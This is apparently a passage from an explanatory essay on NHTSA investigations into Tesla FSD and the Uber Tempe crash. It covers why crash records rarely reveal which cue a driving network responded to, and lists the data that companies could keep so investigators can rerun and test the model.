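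The investigation still appeared to be open in December 2026. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, a 5 December article that the Chinese outlet 试驾备忘录 (2026) labels as AI-generated, describes it as continuing. The article also gives Elon Musk's reason for using only cameras, which is that conflicting data from several sensors can confuse the system and create more risk than a single type of sensor. Such conflicts are a real engineering problem, but when glare prevents the camera from detecting the car ahead, the conflicting radar data may be the only data that shows it.

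A second investigation concerned the opposite error, unexpected braking, which is often called phantom braking. NHTSA began examining reports of it in Teslas in 2022. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. This reason concerns only the danger, so the closure doesn't mean that the cars braked correctly, or that anyone established whether shadows, bridges or something else triggered the braking.

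False braking and missed hazards should be studied together, because reducing one can increase the other. Suppose a car brakes whenever its estimated probability of an obstacle exceeds 30%. Raising the threshold to 60% will stop some braking for shadows, but the car will also ignore a real vehicle in glare that the network rates at 50%. Uber's one-second delay was a similar compromise. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether its changes to reduce false braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real hazards.

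A third investigation covers traffic violations by FSD, including driving through red lights. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (新华社) reports in *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) that NHTSA opened it in October 2025 with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that FSD had misread the signals. Tesla didn't immediately comment, but updated its software that week. The complaints make a perception error plausible, but a car can recognise a red light correctly and still plan a path through it. Finding out which happened would require comparing the recorded signal state with the planned path.

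### Why crash records seldom identify the feature

The first obstacle is getting access to the records. For the Mountain View crash, the NTSB could read the car's speeds and steering angles from a log that Tesla kept for its own purposes. The standard event data recorder didn't show whether Autopilot was on. In 2020, US rules for these recorders covered only 15 types of data, and no commercially available tool could read the other records. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their answers confidential, so the most informative documents may never become public.

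Even a company may lack the right data. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying and analysing crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Uber's records were much better because its car was a test vehicle built to collect data. But the table for the Tempe crash lists only the software's classifications, not which lidar points or edges led it to classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object the next.

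Most errors that don't end in a crash stay hidden because the human driver corrects them. In Mountain View, the two earlier events became public only because the driver later died and the NTSB searched his logs. Nine crashes imply about 900 dangerous errors if drivers correct 99 of every 100, but about 9,000 if they correct 999 of every 1,000. We can't tell from crash counts alone how often perception fails, and a fall in crashes may only mean that drivers have become more attentive.

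Crashes also tend to have several causes. The driver in Mountain View was probably distracted by a game on his phone, and Autopilot's monitoring hadn't ensured that he was watching the road. An earlier crash had destroyed the crash cushion 11 days before, and the NTSB thinks he would probably have survived if someone had repaired it. Tesla argued that the driver decides where Autopilot is suitable, and its instructions warned against using it where lane markings were faded or ambiguous. The NTSB replied that such misuse was foreseeable and that Tesla should have limited where the system could operate. These arguments are about responsibility and don't help establish what the network responded to.

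Better perception was one of several things that could have prevented the Tempe crash. The operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. METRO Magazine reports that the NTSB also blamed an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber's self-driving division. Uber said it regretted Herzberg's death and was committed to "further prioritize safety", according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

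Finally, one investigation can include crashes that involved very different networks. NHTSA's visibility investigation covers every version of FSD, and Tesla may have retrained the network many times between the first crash and the last. A feature that explains one crash may not have contributed to another, so investigators need to match each crash to its exact software version.

### What to record

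NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of what a crash investigator needs, including video, software versions, alerts, the planned path and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. None of its 24 requests is for a copy of the model that investigators could run. Without one, they can study what the car did, but they can't change an image or remove an internal feature to find out why.

To make those tests possible, a company would need to keep:

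1. **The exact images that entered the network,** after cropping and resizing, for at least 15 seconds before the crash. For seven cameras that each supply ten images a second at 448 by 280 pixels, this takes about 400 megabytes without compression.
2. **Every other input,** including speed, recent path, route and data from other sensors, with a common clock.
3. **A runnable copy of the model,** with its weights, settings and camera calibration. For models that sample their paths at random, the record must also include the random seed. Investigators can then recreate the internal activity, so the car doesn't have to store it.
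4. **Intermediate results where they exist,** such as lane lines with their confidence, object categories and tracking histories. The record should show when the software discarded something as well as what it kept.
5. **The planned path and the main alternatives,** with their scores, alongside the commands that reached the steering and brakes.
6. **The driver's actions and the alerts,** so that investigators can separate the system's steering from the driver's corrections.
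7. **Near misses and ordinary trips through the same place.** Without these, an investigator can't tell whether a cue present at the crash was also present on the days when nothing went wrong.

With such a record from Mountain View, an investigator could first run the original images and check that the software again steered left. They could then restore the faded line, separately remove the clearer line on the far side of the gore, and finally reduce the glare. If only the restored line kept the car in its lane, the faded paint would be the best explanation. If reducing the glare worked just as well, the paint and the sun might both have been necessary, and repainting the road would have fixed the problem only at this location.
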